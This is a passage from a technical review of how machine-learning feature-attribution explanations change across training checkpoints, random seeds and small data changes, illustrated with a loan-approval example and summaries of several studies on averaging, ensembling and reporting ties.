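How much explanations change between checkpoints also seems to depend heavily on the task. For Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, Sengupta and colleagues report 0.93 on electricity demand, 0.68 on recordings of brain activity and 0.32 on movement data from phones. The main results table labels these numbers as drift, where higher is worse, but the appendices describe them as scores where higher is better. The second reading is more likely, because the same column contains a negative value for another explainer, and a distance can't be negative. On that reading, explanations were steady for electricity demand and changed a lot for phone movement data.

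Explanations can also start changing again after a period of little change. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines Olmo-3-7B-Think, a language model with published checkpoints from the later stages of its training. The researchers chose cases in which the model failed to follow instructions after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, and measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the failure at later checkpoints. The largest changes came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A second notable drop came between steps 8,000 and 10,000, mostly in the contributions of the query and the answer. Some of the early change probably reflects how the researchers chose the cases, since further training is likely to fix some of the failures found at step 1,000. This wouldn't explain the second drop as easily.

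In *Explainability From Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) tracked explanations over much longer runs. They trained four models to predict which T-cell receptors, the proteins that immune cells use to recognise fragments of viruses and tumours, bind to which fragments. They trained the models for 50 to 300 epochs and explained their predictions at about 50 points in each run.

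Unlike most studies of explanations, this one has a physical reference, a set of 388 experimentally determined structures that show which parts of the receptor and the fragment are close to each other. The *binding region hit rate* is calculated by taking the quarter of positions with the highest importance scores and finding what share of them are also among the closest quarter. Random scores would get about 0.25.

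The hit rates of one model, TCR-SRIM, fluctuated substantially throughout 200 epochs. This model builds a map of likely contacts as part of making its prediction, so the fluctuations can't be noise from a separate explainer. When Li, Yin and colleagues also trained the model to match experimentally determined structures, the hit rates became stable within about 70 epochs. Structures predicted by other software generally helped too, but the least accurate ones gave less stable results. TCR-SRIM was a weak predictor, scoring 0.58 to 0.64 on tests where guessing gets 0.5, so it may have had little consistent evidence to rely on.

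In another model, TULIP, the most important features changed late in training. When the input included the molecule that presents the fragment to the T cell, a group of features covering both chains of the receptor became the most important only at epoch 192, and stayed so for more than 50 epochs. Comparing two checkpoints from before epoch 192 would have missed this change.

The hit rates are averages, so a steady rate doesn't guarantee that the model keeps highlighting the same positions. The study's timelines of important features also need caution, because they mark a feature as active when its importance is high relative to its own values during the run. Even a feature whose importance hardly changes will therefore have active periods. Dhayalkar's median has the same problem. Li, Yin and colleagues found similar timelines with three seeds for two of the models, but they compared them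 by eye and did not calculate the overlap.

### How small steps can look like stable explanations

A model's weights usually change less towards the end of training, because many schedules lower the learning rate and the gradients tend to shrink as the training error falls. Neighbouring checkpoints then have almost the same weights, so their explanations will usually be similar even if the explainer is poor.

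Sengupta and colleagues express this as a bound. Let $\theta_k$ be the weights at checkpoint $k$, and assume that a small change in the weights can change the explanation by at most $L$ times as much:

$$d\big(E(f_k, x),\, E(f_{k+1}, x)\big) \le L\,\|\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\|$$

The average change over a run is then at most $L$ times the average distance between neighbouring checkpoints. If the steps shrink towards zero, the change in the explanations must shrink towards zero too. Meyer and colleagues prove a related bound for input gradients. Top-k lists are a partial exception, because two features with nearly equal scores can swap places after a tiny change in the weights.

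The effect can be enormous. To train one of their base models to convergence on life-expectancy data, Meyer and colleagues ran 4,000 epochs and cut the learning rate by 10% every 40 epochs. By the end, the rate was about 1/34,000 of its starting value. We can add up the learning rates to see how much movement they allow:

| Part of the run | Equivalent number of epochs at the starting rate |
|---|---|
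| Epochs 1 to 1,000 | 371 |
| Epochs 3,001 to 4,000 | 0.14 |
| Epochs 4,001 to 5,000, if the schedule continued | 0.01 |

For gradients of a given size, the last 1,000 epochs of this run combined could move the weights only about a seventh as far as one epoch at the start, so almost any explainer would look stable over them. If the learning rate went back up, the explanations might start changing again.

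The simplest control is to choose pairs of checkpoints between which the predictor has changed by the same amount, even if the checkpoints in a pair are many epochs apart.

| Checkpoints | Average change in refusal probability | Shared features in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs 10 and 20 | 0.08 | 6 |
| Epochs 70 and 80 | 0.01 | 9 |
| Epochs 70 and 200 | 0.08 | 6 |

The third row shows that the explanations are as sensitive as before, although the first two rows suggest that they have settled. The same change in the predictions still replaces four features out of ten. If epochs 70 and 200 had shared nine features, that would be evidence that the explanations had become steadier for a given change in the predictions.

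It is usually better to match checkpoints by their predictions than by the distance between their weights. Two networks can have very different weights and compute the same function, for instance if one has the same hidden units in a different order. Even without such reordering, weight distance can be a poor guide to how much explanations change. In Meyer and colleagues' life-expectancy experiments, the weights changed by 1.53 on average after fine-tuning and by 3.50 after retraining from scratch. The input gradients changed by 0.122 and 0.150 respectively, a much smaller relative difference.

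Because explainers also depend on nearby inputs, the matching should include slightly altered copies of the probe instances.

As a stronger control, the lender can train several networks with different seeds and compare their explanations at the same epoch. These networks share no recent checkpoint, so a low learning rate can't produce high overlap by keeping them close to one. If their overlap, corrected for chance, rises with training length, that would be good evidence that longer training leads to more consistent explanations. If overlap rises between neighbouring checkpoints but not between independent runs, each network is settling on its own explanation.

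### What a comparison of two late epochs can show

Comparing two late checkpoints is the right test for some purposes. A lender choosing between the models from epochs 70 and 80, for example, wants to know whether applicants would get different reasons. If the two models' top-ten feature lists share nine features, most of the reasons will be the same, and it doesn't matter to the applicants whether a low learning rate is responsible. But this overlap doesn't show how similar the reasons would be if the lender retrained the model from scratch.

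The model changes little between late checkpoints, so their explanations tend to overlap. Low overlap between them is therefore stronger evidence of instability than high overlap is of stability. This applies to ExplaiNE's low score in the drug-response test if both predictors came from one run.

Comparing several explainers on the same two late checkpoints can show which explainer's lists changed least between those checkpoints. The ranking could differ earlier in training, when the model is changing faster.

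## How much explanations change with a new seed or slightly different data

Retraining a model with a new seed is a harsher test of explanation stability than training it for a few more epochs. It can also happen by accident, when a developer forgets to fix the seed.

### Seeds and the order of the training data

In an early study, *Agree to Disagree* (2021), Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed fine-tuned networks with the same architecture to recognise oedema, a build-up of fluid, on chest X-rays. Accuracy stayed close to 76% across seeds, but the SHAP explanations had a "consistency" of only 33%.

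This doesn't mean that the explanations had a third of their pixels in common. For each pair of networks, the researchers trained a simple classifier to work out which of the two an explanation came from. If $M_{ab}$ is the classifier's accuracy for networks $a$ and $b$, and there are $P$ pairs, the consistency is

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\big|M_{ab} - 0.5\big|$$

Consistency is 100% when the classifier is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and 0% when it is always right. A consistency of 33% means the classifier picked the right network about 83% of the time.

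This measure can be low even if nobody's main reason changes. Suppose one network gives every applicant a score of 0.30 for income and 0.20 for credit score, and the retrained network gives every applicant 0.31 and 0.20. The classifier can tell the two apart every time, so the consistency is 0, but income is still everyone's main reason. The measure can also be high when everyone's main reason changes. Suppose retraining swaps the explanations of two equally large groups, so that people refused for low income are now refused for their credit score, and vice versa. The two networks produce the same collection of explanations overall, so the classifier can do no better than chance and the consistency is 1.

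It is also unclear how the researchers tested the classifier, because the paper describes $M$ as its average *training* accuracy over ten folds. If the classifier saw the test explanations during training, its accuracy is too high, since a classifier with thousands of input pixels can partly memorise its examples. The true consistency would then be above 33%.

The paper's abstract contrasts the 33% with 94% for kernel methods, but the 94% comes from a support vector machine (SVM) that classified handwritten digits, not X-rays. On the same digits, single neural networks scored between 0% and 7%, and an ensemble of ten networks scored 22%, so the gap on identical data is even wider than the abstract suggests. This gap reflects the predictors more than SHAP. Like the penalised logistic regressions in Bensmail's gene study, an SVM has a single best solution for given data and settings, so a new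 seed changes little.

The X-ray networks had more consistent explanations than the digit networks, even though the digit task was much easier. One possible reason is that the X-ray networks all started from the same pretrained weights.

In *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations* (2022), the same team applied the measure to six tasks that used tables of medical and genetic data. For each task, they trained ten networks with different seeds and ten with different orders of the training data. The consistency of the SHAP explanations ranged from 2% for predicting deaths in hospital to 59% for predicting which patients had a raised marker of diabetes. The hospital data set was by far the largest, with 383,220 patients, so a lot of data doesn't guarantee consistent explanations. But the hospital networks also differed most in how well they predicted,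 which may partly explain their low consistency.

### Starting weights matter most on tables

Apicella and colleagues varied the starting weights, the data order and dropout separately on five data sets. Three were tables, including one based on recordings of spoken letters, and two were sets of small images. When two networks gave the same answer, the researchers counted how many features were among the most important for both.

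On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap in features more than changing only the order of the training data or only which units dropout switched off. The pattern was similar for all four explainers: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (which covers part of the input and measures how the output changes) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer). Apicella and colleagues present the overlaps as graphs, so this ranking is more reliable than exact figures read from them.

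The sources of randomness differed much less on the images. The researchers used a different architecture for images, so they can't tell whether the type of data or the type of network is responsible. They suggest that accidental agreement may also play a part, because the top 10% of a small colour photograph contains about 307 values, whereas the top 10% of a table may contain only a few features. But two random lists share $k/n$ of their features on average, or about 10% in both cases. Short lists do make individual comparisons erratic. One table has 21 features, so its top 10% is two features and the overlap for any one instance can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

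Watson and colleagues, in contrast, found similar consistency whether they changed the seed, the data order or the dropout. The two results are compatible, because the digit networks' scores were so close to 0 that they left little room for a difference. Watson's team also changed the dropout *rate*, while Apicella's kept the rate at 0.5 and changed only the random draws.

Apicella and colleagues also varied how far a network's accuracy could fall below the best network's, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. On the images, this limit made almost no difference to the overlap. Keeping only the most accurate reruns may therefore not produce matching explanations.

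### Language models and missing words

Language models usually start from shared pretrained weights, which removes much of the variation in starting weights. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested how much the explanations still vary. For each data set, they fine-tuned a language model 200 times with different seeds, kept a group of models with about the same accuracy, and explained only texts that all of those models classified the same way. The seed controlled the data order, dropout and the starting weights of the final classification layer.

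The explainer was LRP, which uses no random sampling. The measure was the correlation with the mean explanation, so a value near 1 means the explanations highlight similar words across models.

Their first task was deliberately easy. Each sentence had ten words and contained either "John" or "James", and the model had to tell the two kinds apart. All 100 models did so perfectly. The explanations were almost identical across models, with a high score only for the name. Shuffling the words of every sentence made the explanations slightly less stable, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one of the texts compared.

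The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the presence or absence of "John" separated the two classes. The models still classified every sentence correctly. Explanations for sentences with "John" stayed stable, but for the other sentences the correlation dropped to about 0.7. LRP can only give scores to words that are in the text, so it had no good way to represent the absence of "John" as evidence.

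Even 0.7 may overstate how meaningful the agreement is. Random explanations would score about 0, so the models' explanations do agree to some extent, but the pattern they share is not very informative. On average, they seemed to give the highest scores to words at the start and end of the sentence and next to the replaced word.

The largest difference in stability was between two realistic tasks. Explanations were more stable when the models sorted research abstracts into astrophysics and number theory than when they sorted French newspaper articles into information and opinion. Loncour and colleagues suspect that this is because the two scientific fields use clearly different words, while recognising an opinion depends on how words relate to each other. This fits the experiment with the names, but other differences between the tasks could also be responsible. The newspaper articles were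 in a different language and more than twice as long on average, and the models that classified them were less accurate (about 96% against 99.8%).

For a lender, this suggests that explanations will be most stable when one or two features clearly decide the case. They are likely to vary more when the decision depends on a combination of weak signals or on something the explainer can't represent.

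### Is it the model or the explainer?

Some of the change in SHAP explanations after retraining may be noise from the explainer itself, which LRP does not add. Hwang and colleagues used their dual-seed protocol to compare this noise with the change caused by retraining. They tested five types of model, from decision trees to neural networks, on four data sets.

| Data set | Records | Source of the larger changes |
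|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | Usually the model |
| German Credit | 988 | Usually the model |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | The explainer |
| Census income | 45,960 | The explainer |

Hwang and colleagues explain the first two rows by saying that models vary more when they have little training data. With a few hundred records, many rules fit about equally well, and the seed helps determine which one a model learns. Adding records eliminates some of those rules.

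More training data doesn't reduce explainer noise in the same way. SHAP's background sample contained 100 rows in these comparisons. Suppose that the model's output has a standard deviation of 0.2 across background rows. An average over 100 rows then has a standard error of

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.02$$

If two features' scores differ by less than 0.02, another background sample could easily reverse their order. This noise is about the same whether the lender has 1,000 records or 45,000, but the models agree more as the training set grows, so the noise makes up a larger part of the total change.

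The smallest data set also has a slight advantage. Its training set has only 313 records, so two random background samples of 100 records share about 32 on average. Two samples of the same size from the census training set, which has 36,768 records, would usually share none.

The results for the two data sets with eight features suggest that the models matter more than the noise here. In the SHAP reruns described earlier, the neural network's top-3 lists crossed the threshold slightly less often on the larger data set, the census data (24%), than on the diabetes data (30%). Since the noise was no worse on the census data, the balance probably shifted because models trained on more data gave more similar explanations.

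The noise was greater on Give Me Some Credit. Hwang and colleagues found that the feature with the highest average score for each person came first in about 70% of runs, compared with 96% to 97% on the two small data sets. Scores on Give Me Some Credit were often close together, so small fluctuations were enough to change the order. For several types of model, explanations of confident predictions on this data set varied more than explanations of uncertain ones.

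The two large and two small data sets also differ in ways other than size, so comparing them can't establish that size is the cause. The result for German Credit is the least certain, because the researchers couldn't fully control SHAP's randomness there.

The balance can be very different with another explainer. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* examined neural networks that predict whether students will pass an online course. Its explainer searched for the smallest changes to a student's behaviour that would change the prediction and turned them into importance scores between 0 and 1.

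The importance scores changed a lot across five training seeds and very little across five explainer seeds. For one course, the time students spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 for one network and 0.00 for another. How much of each video students replayed was important for only two of the five networks. Yet the networks' balanced accuracy, which gives passing and failing students equal weight, was about 98% for that course and varied by only about one percentage point.

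Changing the explainer seed had almost no effect on the explanations for the smallest course, with 452 students, or the largest, with 5,643, so the size of the data set can't explain this result. A more likely reason is that the explainer doesn't estimate its scores from a small background sample, as SHAP does, and its search apparently ended in nearly the same place each time. But the study tested the explainer seeds on only the most accurate network for each course, and the search might be less reliable on others.

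So a lender can't assume that either the explainer's randomness or retraining has a negligible effect on explanations. If it uses SHAP with a small background sample and has plenty of training data, rerunning the explainer on the same model is a sensible first check. If the results barely change, the lender will learn more from training another model.

### Small changes to the training data

Meyer and colleagues also compared how much the results of four explainers change when a network is retrained from scratch on slightly different data. They added random noise to the HELOC loan data and the Adult income data, and later years to the life-expectancy data.

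Each cell in the table gives the top-3 sign agreement, followed by the signed-set agreement (the share of instances that kept the same signed list).

| Explainer | Life expectancy (18 features) | HELOC (23 features) | Adult (6 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients (saliency) | 0.63 / 18% | 0.51 / 7% | 0.87 / 62% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94 / 91% | 0.94 / 90% | 0.98 / 96% |
| LIME | 0.69 / 27% | 0.63 / 18% | 0.95 / 86% |
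| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 / 13% | 0.64 / 19% | 0.88 / 65% |

For plain gradients on the loan data, lengthening the lists from three features to five reduced the share of identical signed lists from 7% to 1%. The scores for LIME and Kernel SHAP include noise from the explainers themselves as well as the effect of retraining.

SmoothGrad was by far the most stable. Its average hides an uneven pattern, though. On the loan data, 90% of applicants kept the same signed top-3 list, and the overall sign agreement was 0.94. The other 10% must therefore have had an average agreement of only about 0.4:

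$$0.90 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0.4 = 0.94$$

Most applicants' explanations didn't change at all, but the rest lost more than half of their reasons. SmoothGrad also did about as well with five features as with three, while the share of identical lists fell sharply for the other explainers on the loan data. SmoothGrad may find reasons that really are stable, or averaging over many noisy copies of an application may make different applicants' explanations more alike. Comparing different applicants' lists would help show which explanation is right.

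Scores on the Adult data are high partly because it has only six features. Two random top-3 lists would share half their features on average, compared with 13% on the loan data.

LIME, Kernel SHAP and plain gradients are harder to rank. On the loan data, LIME had higher sign agreement than plain gradients (0.63 against 0.51). But on consistent direction of contribution, which checks only the signs, LIME scored 0.45 and plain gradients 0.88, possibly because LIME can leave a feature out of its linear model. The feature's score is then 0, which has no sign to match. Kernel SHAP and LIME differed by only 0.01 on sign agreement for the loan data, which means little because the researchers tested both on only 100 randomly chosen cases.

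The amount of noise in the data also mattered. Meyer and colleagues' table uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. On the loan data, agreement between plain gradients started to fall sharply above that level, while SmoothGrad was less affected.

In all of these comparisons, the retrained network starts from the same initial weights as the original. Given Apicella and colleagues' results on tabular data, a lender who changes the seed as well as the data would probably see less agreement than the table shows.

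### Advice that stops working after an update

A *counterfactual explanation* tells the applicant what change would reverse the decision, such as raising their income from $30,000 to $38,000. We can test its stability by making that change to the application and checking whether the retrained model approves it. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a refusal probability of 0.50 or more. The old model gives the changed application 0.48, so the advice works, but the retrained model gives it 0.53, so the advice fails. Income could still be the main reason in both models' attributions, so a measure of overlap would miss the problem. Counterfactuals are especially vulnerable because many methods look for the smallest change that works, which leaves the applicant just below the cutoff. Advising an income of $42,000 would leave more room for the model to change, but the applicant would have to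 earn more. Meyer and colleagues cite several methods for making such advice survive a model update, most of which adapt the explanation rather than the model. The student-course study used a counterfactual explainer but compared importance scores, so it doesn't show how often the suggested changes stop working.

### Which explanations changed most

Explainers can be ranked only where researchers tested them on the same predictors. In Meyer and colleagues' comparison, plain gradients had the lowest sign agreement on the loan data and Kernel SHAP had the lowest on life expectancy, while SmoothGrad scored much higher on both. In Watson and colleagues' X-ray experiment, Integrated Gradients was more sensitive to the seed than SHAP, with 20% consistency compared with 33%. Changes in explanations were especially large with new starting weights on tables and texts without a telltale word, and with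 small data sets when the explainer was SHAP.

Percentages from different studies should not be ranked together, because even two measures of the same explanations can produce different rankings. Watson and colleagues used the same genetic data for two tasks, predicting an organism's kingdom and predicting its type of DNA. By their main measure, explanations were more consistent for the DNA task (34% against 22%). By a second measure, which compares the overall distributions of the scores, they were more consistent for the kingdom task (35% against 28%).

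The measures also have different starting points. The table shows roughly what each would give for two sets of completely random explanations.

| Measure | Identical explanations | Random explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (Watson and colleagues) | 100% | About 100% |
| Correlation with the mean (Loncour and colleagues) | 1 | About 0 |
| Shared features in the top 10% (Apicella and colleagues) | 100% | About 10% |
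| Top-3 sign agreement on HELOC (Meyer and colleagues) | 1 | About 0.07 |
| Same signed top-3 list on HELOC (Meyer and colleagues) | 100% | Less than 0.01% |
| Top-3 lists over the threshold on Give Me Some Credit (Hwang and colleagues) | 0% | About 99% |

Random explanations do well on the first measure because a classifier can't distinguish one set of random scores from another. The 33% for X-rays is therefore lower than random explanations would get. The 0.51 for plain gradients on the loan data is almost eight times the chance level.

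## Why explanations change, and what makes them steadier

Retraining can change an explanation for three main reasons. Several different models may fit the data equally well, so which one the lender gets depends on chance. New data change a network's weights, and its explanations may be very sensitive to those weights. The explainer's random sampling can also change the result. The lender needs to know which of these caused the change, because a remedy for one may not help with the others. For example, running SHAP repeatedly on a single model averages out sampling noise but can't show what another training run would have produced.

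### Two nearly identical features

Suppose the lender records each applicant's income twice, once from tax returns and once from bank statements, and the two figures have a correlation of 0.99. One training run produces model A, which uses only the tax figure. Another produces model B, which uses only the bank figure. The models are otherwise identical:

$$f_A = 0.25 - 0.20\,\text{tax} + 0.20\,\text{debt} - 0.05\,\text{tenure}$$

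$$f_B = 0.25 - 0.20\,\text{bank} + 0.20\,\text{debt} - 0.05\,\text{tenure}$$

The models output the probability of refusal, and each feature is measured in standard deviations from its average. In linear models like these, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its value. One applicant has a tax figure of −1.5, a bank figure of −1.4, a debt of 1 and a job tenure of −1.

| | Model A | Model B | Average |
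|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tax returns) | **0.30** | 0 | 0.15 |
| Income (bank statements) | 0 | **0.28** | 0.14 |
| Debt | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.20** |
| Job tenure | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Refusal probability | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The predictions are almost the same, but the main reason in model A has a score of zero in model B. Across all applicants, the two models' outputs typically differ by about 0.03. Only training examples where the applicant's two income figures conflict could help determine which model is better, and there are very few of them.

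In 2022, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, worked out how much freedom correlated features leave in a linear model. They consider every model whose loss is within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and show that the range of weights a feature can have grows with its covariance with another feature. For two features with variance 1, correlation $\rho$ and no penalty on the weights, the width of this range works out as

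$$2\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho^2}}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the range is 2.3 times as wide as for uncorrelated features, and at 0.99 it is 7.1 times as wide. If the range includes zero, two nearly optimal models can give the feature opposite signs, so it counts against the applicant in one explanation and in their favour in the other.

Brunet and colleagues also tested models on real data about credit card payments, loan delinquency and car insurance claims. For each data set, they trained the best-performing type of model 100 times with different seeds and compared Shapley explanations for 1,000 people. They used the same random samples for every model, so two identical models would have had identical explanations.

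The signed top-3 lists differed in 36% to 72% of comparisons between two models, depending on the data set and the background. At least one top-5 feature changed sign in 0.6% to 20% of comparisons. Sign changes were more common when the models had different settings or architectures. Among the best 36 of 1,224 such models, a top-5 feature changed sign in up to 63% of comparisons.

The lender can't reliably find the affected applicants by looking for unstable predictions. On the credit card and insurance data, Brunet and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much the models disagreed about a person's prediction and how much their explanations agreed (−0.17 to 0.23). On the loan data the correlation was −0.34 to −0.58, so explanations tended to be less stable where the models disagreed more about the prediction.

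### Why a better explainer can't settle the order

A better explainer might seem to be the answer. But Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties if training can produce models like A and B:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature a higher importance than another, the ranking puts it higher.
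- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The proof assumes only that two of the possible models order some pair of features in opposite ways. A complete ranking has to put one of the two income figures first, say the tax figure. If the ranking is stable, the tax figure also comes first for model B. But model B gives the bank figure more importance, so a faithful ranking would put the bank figure first. A complete ranking therefore cannot be both stable and faithful.

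Caraker and colleagues checked this proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. The proof applies to any explainer, however accurate, whose importance scores can reverse in this way. But "stable" is a very strict condition here, because a single reversed pair in a single model violates it. The theorem doesn't show how often rankings reverse, or that the rest of the list is unreliable. For example, models A and B both rank debt above job tenure.

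Estimating how often and how badly rankings reverse requires further assumptions. If two features play exactly the same role in the data and the training method favours neither, each should rank higher in half of all runs. For gradient-boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues also derive the ratio of the favoured feature's importance to its near-duplicate's, which is $1/(1-\rho^2)$. The derivation assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it, and it uses a simplified account of how the trees choose splits.

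At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.26. The researchers measured split counts and found a ratio of 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth three. They describe their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. The computer check confirms that the formula follows from the assumptions, but not that real trees satisfy them.

Two highly correlated features can keep a stable order across retrained models if one is clearly more important. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on breast cancer data. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their order differed in only 2% of comparisons between models. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area", which both measure the size of cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98 and about equal importance, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons.

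It is less clear how much two features must differ in importance for their order to stay stable. In the paper's synthetic tests with a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differ by 0.2, one table shows the order reversing 48% of the time and another shows it never reversing.

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They consider this a lower bound because the survey had only a 32% chance of detecting a reversal rate of 10%, their threshold for instability. But they warn that their experiments also changed the data split with each seed, which can exaggerate the seed's effect. When they fixed the split for the breast cancer data, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

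### Averaging over models and reporting ties

The lender can escape the impossibility by giving up completeness. Caraker and colleagues train 25 models with different seeds, average each feature's importance over all of them, and report a tie when neither of two features is clearly ahead. Let $\bar D$ be the average difference between two features' importances over $M$ models, and $s_D$ the standard deviation of that difference. The test is

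$$Z = \frac{|\bar D|}{s_D/\sqrt{M}}$$

and a value below 1.96 counts as a tie.

The ties are essential. If two features are exactly interchangeable, an average over 25 models will still put one of them slightly ahead, and an average over 25 other models is just as likely to favour the other. If one feature really is more important, averaging will eventually reveal it. To get the order right 95% of the time, the lender needs about

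$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, where $\Delta$ is the true average difference and $\sigma$ its standard deviation across models. If $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, 11 models are enough. For worst perimeter and worst area, it is only 0.15 of $\sigma$, and the lender would need about 120.

This explains why 25 models were enough in some tests but not in others. In a synthetic test with a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduced the reversal rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. For worst perimeter and worst area, the rate fell only from 45% to 30%. The paper reports a rate of 0% for averages over 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50 models for this test, so all the averages contained the same models and were identical. By their formula, an average over 50 models would still get the order wrong about 14% of the time.

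Resampling SHAP for a single model was no substitute for training more models. In the same synthetic test, it left the reversal rate at 18.8%.

When features duplicate each other, averaging can produce a main reason that none of the models produces on its own. In the table above, income is the main reason in both models, but the average splits its score between two figures, so the applicant would be told that debt is the main reason. SHAP scores are additive, so the lender can avoid this by summing the two income scores before ranking. Income then scores 0.30 in model A and 0.28 in model B, ahead of debt in both. Caraker and colleagues also recommend reporting a total for each group of correlated features. The lender could instead drop one of the income figures from the model if this doesn't reduce accuracy.

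Another option is to keep only the comparisons on which all the models agree. This gives a *partial order*, which leaves some pairs of features unranked. Models A and B agree on only one comparison, that debt matters more than job tenure. With the income scores combined, they agree on the whole order: income, debt, job tenure.

Unanimity is a strict rule because each additional model can only remove comparisons, and one unusual run can remove many. The lender could require 95% agreement instead. Caraker and colleagues tested a related method that ranks two features only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. At a correlation of 0.9, it had a reversal rate of 3.1% but left about 18 of 40 pairs unranked.

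Telling a loan applicant that two factors are tied can be more useful than ranking them arbitrarily. American lenders have to state the principal reasons for refusing a loan. Caraker and colleagues describe a model in which low income and a high debt-to-income ratio are about equally important, so which one the refusal letter names depends on the random seed. They suggest naming both as joint reasons.

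### Combining the models themselves

In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) combine several networks into one predictor, an *ensemble*, and explain the ensemble's output. For exact SHAP scores and plain gradients, explaining the average of several models' outputs gives the same result as averaging their explanations. The researchers trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial data sets, changing only the starting weights, and compared ensembles that shared no members. The table shows results for top-5 lists on the HELOC loan data. DeepSHAP is a version of SHAP for neural networks.

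| | SmoothGrad: sign agreement / same signed list | DeepSHAP: sign agreement / same signed list |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 0.65 / 6% | 0.75 / 18% |
| Ensembles of four networks | 0.81 / 25% | 0.84 / 39% |
| Ensembles of four networks plus variants | 0.90 / 55% | 0.90 / 55% |

The variants in the last row are extra networks that need little or no additional training. Some are copies of a trained network with small random changes to the weights. Others lie on a curve between the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ of two trained networks:

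$$w(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Training adjusts $\theta$, which bends the curve so that the networks along it all have a low loss. With plain gradients, ordinary ensembles needed 12 trained networks to produce the same signed top-5 list for about 40% of HELOC applicants, while ensembles with both kinds of variant needed only two. But for DeepSHAP on German Credit, ensembles of four networks with both kinds of variant did no better than ordinary ones.

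Ley and colleagues found that larger random changes to the weights could keep making explanations more alike even as accuracy fell, so they allowed accuracy to drop by at most one percentage point.

The 6% for single networks is a reason to be cautious about SmoothGrad. The figure was 90% in Meyer and colleagues' experiments, where the networks shared their starting weights. New starting weights probably account for much of the gap, but the networks also differed in other ways, and Ley and colleagues left out weight decay because it might have hidden the instability they wanted to study.

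An average explanation describes the ensemble, which may not be the model that makes the decisions. Suppose the lender deploys model A but reports the average explanation. The bank figure gets a score of 0.14, although model A does not use it. If the applicant corrected an error in their bank statements, the decision would stay the same.

Deploying the ensemble solves this problem. Ley and colleagues found that ensembles were also more accurate than single networks, but each prediction requires running every member. If the lender deploys only one model, it can use the average to check which reasons are stable, but it still needs that model's own scores to find the model's errors.

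### From a change in the data to a change in the explanation

Even if training always led to a single best model, new data would change which model is best. Meyer and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much this can change input gradients. They first bound the change in the weights, then work out how much that change can affect the gradients.

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the weights before and after fine-tuning on the new data. To measure the change in the data, pair each old record with a new one so that the average distance $d$ within pairs is as small as possible. Then

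$$\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\| \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d}{\gamma}} + C$$

$L$ limits how quickly the loss can change as the inputs change, and $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, which adds a penalty of $\gamma\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. The old weights minimized the loss on the old data, so their loss can rise by at most $L\,d$ on the new data. Weight decay makes the loss increase by at least $\gamma$ times the squared distance from the new minimum. Together, these two facts limit how far the new minimum can be from the old weights. $C$, which Meyer and colleagues expect to be small, allows for a difference between the lowest achievable losses on the two data sets.

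The limit on the gradients is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|\nabla_x f(x;\theta_1) - \nabla_x f(x;\theta_2)\big\| \le S\,\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\|$$

where $S$ is the gradients' average sensitivity to the weights, taken along a straight line from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, they show that

$$S \le \mathbb{E}\,\|\theta\| + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\phi(\theta)$$

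Here $\beta$ is the maximum curvature of the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input. The path norm $\phi(\theta)$ grows with the products of the weights along each path from input to output.

According to these formulas, more weight decay, smaller weights and smoother activation functions should all make explanations steadier. The formulas give upper limits on how much explanations change, so explanations can also be stable when these conditions don't hold. Meyer and colleagues use the formulas to choose what to test rather than to predict exact values.

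The derivation assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum and that each data set has only one minimum. This excludes cases like models A and B. If the lender retrained on the same data with a new seed, $d$ and $C$ would both be 0 and the formula would allow no change. Brunet and colleagues, however, found large changes in that situation.

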